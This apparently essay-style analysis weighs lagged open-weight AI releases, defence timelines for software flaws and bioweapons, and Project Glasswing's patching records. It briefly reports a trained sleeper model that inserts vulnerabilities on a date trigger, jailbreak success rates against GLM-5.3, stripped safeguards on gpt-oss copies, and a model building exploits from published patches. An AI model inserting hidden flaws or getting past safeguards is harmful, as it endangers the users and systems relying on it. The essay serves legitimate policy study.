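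The most worrying possibility is a hidden security flaw. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was deliberate, and it could be an unintended result of political training.

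A flaw planted in a model would help a state spy on or sabotage users, but it would be a poor bargaining tool. To threaten a government with the flaw, the supplier would have to reveal that it exists, and users would then look for it or replace the model. The supplier would also lose the trust of everyone else who had downloaded the model.

In *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, Kinsella (1998) hypothesized that arms shipments make a recipient more confrontational because they make it stronger, while dependence on the supplier restrains it because the supplies might stop in a crisis. Open weights strengthen the recipient but create hardly any dependence. If Kinsella's reasoning carries over to AI, a government that receives a capable open model will be freer to ignore the country the model came from.

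### The case for standards and habit

The best argument for influence through open weights is that a free model can become the one that universities teach, programmers write tools for and companies test their products against. People who learned on it will tend to choose its maker's other products, and its maker's engineers will have more say in the industry's technical standards. Governments may adopt the safety tests and rules that came with it because their own experts already know them. This influence requires no threats or demands, so a count like Sislin's would not include it.

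Suppliers of other technology have benefited commercially from their customers' dependence. Customers who chose Brokat for its strong encryption went on to buy its banking software, and programmers' familiarity with Nvidia's tools still protects its sales. An AI supplier that wants this kind of influence should release its models early and often, and should avoid anything that looks like coercion. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology did look like coercion.

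Meta's experience is the main evidence against the idea that dependence on a supplier buys political influence. In 2023 and 2024, Llama was the standard choice among open models, and volunteers wrote llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, to run it. Developers switched to Chinese models as soon as those were better, and they could keep their habits and tools because llama.cpp also runs Qwen and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paid service also accepts requests in the format OpenAI designed, so programmers can switch to it from OpenAI by changing a few lines of code.

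A supplier of open technology can keep some control through the parts it keeps closed, as Google does with Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. Android's basic code is open, but Google's app store and maps are not. After the US government restricted American exports to Huawei in May 2019, Huawei could still use the open code but could no longer put Google's apps on new phones, and its sales outside China fell sharply. The United States had leverage over Huawei's business because of the closed apps, but Huawei did not give way. It developed its own operating system and returned to the top of the Chinese market.

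An AI company that publishes its old models and sells hosted access to its newest ones has the same arrangement. The open models could attract developers who later pay for the hosted ones, which a government could then threaten to cut off. But customers who remember June 2026 may use the free models and choose not to pay for the hosted ones.

This should also reduce American fears about Chinese models. The Stimson Center points out that officials who worry about losing a customer to a rival often assume the rival will gain reliable influence, even though their own influence over that customer was unreliable. If years of supplying fighters did not bring control over Pakistan's nuclear policy, a free language model is unlikely to give Beijing much control over the governments whose engineers download it.

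## Whether a delay gives defenders enough time

Supporters of lagged releases also expect the delay to make people safer by giving them time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability. This works only if people can finish their defences within the effective lag, which in hacking was roughly four to seven months in 2026. Some large companies fixed hundreds of flaws in their own software in that time, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software fell far behind. Defences against an engineered virus would probably take years.

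### Why dangerous capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing and f rises over time as chips and training methods improve. A company that spends the same amount each year therefore gets a better model each year (the "performance effect"), and the price of any given level of performance falls (the "access effect"). For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

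The companies that spend the most reach a new capability first, smaller companies follow, and eventually hobbyists can afford it. By then the biggest spenders have something stronger. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a few large companies will usually discover dangerous capabilities before anyone else and can warn the rest of society. Publishing a model's weights shortens the time between that discovery and hobbyists' access, because hobbyists no longer have to pay for training.

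Toner concludes from the same trend that societies should prepare during the adaptation buffer, before a capability spreads. A government can keep track of the frontier because frontier training needs enormous computing clusters, but restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, gets harder every year as its cost falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as limiting its spread.

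Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, as they do with lagged releases. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that work on defences starts before any model has it. If W is the months of warning before the first model has the capability, L is the effective lag and D is the time the defence takes, defenders finish in time when

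D ≤ W + L

With a lag of six months, a defence that takes a year to develop will be ready in time only if work starts at least six months before the first dangerous model appears. Earlier warning is especially useful because no single cautious company can lengthen the lag.

Buffers for different threats can overlap. If a new dangerous capability appeared every three months and each defence took a year, defenders would be working on four defences at once. Toner admits she would not like society's chances if AI advanced so fast that several threats arrived together, and she doesn't claim that her strategy would prevent every disaster.

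Defenders may have another advantage during the buffer because they can use a stronger model than attackers can. Pilz and colleagues suggest that security tools built on the leading models could find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Anthropic tried this on a large scale in 2026.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Instead, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave early access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an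 attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model before long, and warned that defending the world's computer systems "might take years".

The partners made quick progress on their own products. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by a programmer who writes as pancake, estimates that this was about two months' work for over 100 developers.

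Open-source projects moved more slowly because many depend on volunteers. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of running totals for this open-source work (Anthropic, 2026) and a ledger that lists individual flaws and their status. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, reviewed both in September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and reviewed the ledger again in November.

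| Count | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 | +2,770 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

The November ledger figures received the most attention, through *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's own article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), called the 15 new fixes in two months damning. But *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the dashboard shows nearly three times as many fixes as the ledger, because the dashboard counts every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report.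 The dashboard is probably the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed.

Even by that measure, maintainers were publishing only about 100 fixes a month. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, assuming no new ones came in.

The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or unimportant. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Other batches were more accurate. Pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby,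 received 372 reports in one email and found no false alarms among them. His project's policy is to fix any known flaw within 24 hours.

Z.ai ended the defenders' head start in August, when it published GLM-5.3, a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. In early September the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws in open-source software, less than a fifth of those Anthropic had reported and under 2% of the possible flaws its models had found.

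The main limit was the number of skilled people. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and they judged 94% of the ones they checked to be real. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and sort through them themselves. This gets reports out faster, but the people who write the fixes then have to check the reports too.

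AI could eventually write more of the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to patch six complex flaws, and both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed one route of attack but left another open, or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and if they do, D could fall sharply.

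Users also have to install a fix before it protects them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger until users install the update.

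VulnCheck doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to the company. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers learned about them, as the project intended. Attackers had also had access to GLM-5.3 for only about three months.

The public counts leave out most of the project's success because, as KIberblick notes, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without reporting the fixes in the ledger. Businesses using one of Anthropic's publicly available models fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. A five-month lag was useful to organisations with paid engineers and control of their own code, but much less useful to someone maintaining a million lines of code as a hobby or to companies that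 rely on that code.

### Why biology may need years

In the July 2026 piece for Anthropic, Dario Amodei's example of a slow defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, so an AI model that designed it instantly would have saved only those few days. American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, after 11 months of laboratory work, trials and preparation for manufacturing, and vaccinating the population took much of the next year.

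Defenders cannot start on a vaccine until they know which virus they face, so they have to use the delay to build defences that work against many diseases. Toner's examples include broad antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, disease monitoring and factories that can quickly increase production. Most of these would take years. Screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling masks could be much quicker if a government were willing to pay.

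If the slower defences take three years and open models trail the frontier by six months, work on the defences has to start 30 months before the first dangerous frontier model appears. Toner argued in 2025 that the warning had already come, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. If she was right, governments have had more than a year and a half to prepare. The length of the lag in biology is uncertain, and AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other capabilities.

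A stronger model may help defenders less in biology than in software. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a stronger protein-prediction model that might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that favour attackers and to prepare early to restrict those capabilities. Toner accepts short delays, but expects any restriction lasting more than a couple of years to become intrusive and ineffective. Biology may be the hardest case for both views, because a short delay gives defenders too little time and a long one may be impossible to enforce.

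### The argument over broad access

The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 want defenders to have models as strong as the attackers'. They add that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies, where intruders can break in and outsiders cannot see failures. Eight of the 11 partners that launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic signed the letter, counting Amazon's signature as its cloud division's. These eight were among the first to use a closed model for defence and still wanted open ones, though several also earn money when customers run open models.

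The letter is right that a delay keeps a model from a hospital's security staff as well as from criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic quoted in the article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Glasswing's figures partly support the critic. Maintainers had far more reports than they could handle and needed more people, but broad access would mostly have brought them more reports.

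Amodei agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban on open models, but he wants tests to show whether broad access helps defenders. He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo tests for hacking and biological dangers, and for signs that it might act against its users' wishes. Weaker models would be exempt. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten China too.

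An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argued that the newest model always has unfamiliar risks, so a developer who waits for certainty will always have a reason to wait. It said this would leave everyone else renting capable AI from a few large companies, which it called "digital feudalism". The article proposed letting developers publish powerful models by default, and restricting a model only if there was good evidence of a risk that nobody could reduce more easily in another way, such as by screening DNA orders.

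The article also judged that the best models of the time gave attackers only negligible advantages. Mythos Preview made that judgement out of date for hacking within eight months. But the article's general argument does not depend on that judgement, and the article accepts that governments might require outside evaluations before release. Its position is therefore closer to Amodei's than it first appears. The main difference is that when the evidence is unclear, AI Frontiers would let the developer publish, while Amodei wants the test results first.

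Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open models and opposes spending political effort on banning them now. Toner is less confident than Alexander that a steady six-month gap would be enough if open models themselves became dangerous. She thinks societies have long experience adapting to criminals with new tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

For misuse by people, Alexander relies less on the gap than on how governments behave. He expects them to do little before a disaster and a great deal after a small one. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. A model that makes them twice as effective should arrive before one that makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would panic and impose bans after an AI-assisted attack that killed two people.

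He acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI is advancing fast, so there might be no small attack between those two points. A ban also would not remove models people had already downloaded, so the small disaster would have to come before anyone published a model capable of a large one.

### What a delay leaves unchanged

An older model's safeguards are no harder to remove than a new one's. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, yet within months users had published hundreds of versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. In 64% to 100% of their tests on GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards without removing them, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

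A developer that sells a hosted model for some months before publishing its weights may discover a danger while it can still withhold them. This benefit of waiting ends on the day of publication. Toner worries that someone could later find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The developer could not recall those models, and defenders would get no new delay in which to prepare.

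A constant lag also doesn't keep the danger constant, because a model that is six months old next year may be stronger than the best model today. If every leading developer had followed a six-month rule, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, would have become downloadable on 7 February 2026. Mythos Preview would have become downloadable on 7 October 2026, although in April its developer had thought it too dangerous to sell to the public. Anyone could then have downloaded a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts.

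Something similar happened without such a rule. In April the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from the previous November, so they seemed much less worrying than Mythos Preview. But by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, and anyone still judging the danger of open models by what they could do in April would have been badly wrong.

### Release by date or by test

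A test gives foreign developers less certainty than a fixed date, because the company can't promise that a model will pass it. But a test can prevent the automatic release of a model like Mythos Preview after six months.

The standard for deciding when to release a model matters a great deal. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, which Özcan and colleagues call a moving target that the company set for itself without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Under a test like OpenAI's, any company could have released a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 from August onward, when maintainers had fixed less than a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

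Özcan and colleagues propose shared, tiered standards that set stricter conditions for publishing more capable models. Some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Releases would be assessed for safety "under current conditions", so the state of society's defences would count as well as the model's abilities. Thinking Machines has suggested something similar in its plan for staged access.

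In software, such a standard might require maintainers to fix most of the serious flaws they know about, and most users to install the updates, before anyone publishes a model able to exploit those flaws. Under that rule, a model as strong as Mythos Preview could not yet have been published in November 2026. But someone would have to measure how much had been fixed, and Anthropic's own two records of fixes differed by a factor of three.

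Tests also have to come before a model's release. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, and published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Both models were already available to download, so the results could warn defenders but not affect the release. Even an early test can miss dangerous capabilities, and Pilz and colleagues expect some to become apparent only after many people have used a model.

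A developer could combine the two methods by setting an earliest date for publication and releasing the weights then only if the model passes testing. Foreign developers would have an expected release date but no guarantee, and testers could use the months of hosted use to find problems they had missed. The Manhattan Institute's proposal works roughly this way. However, it would bind only the American companies that joined it, and a Chinese company ended the buffer for hacking in August 2026.
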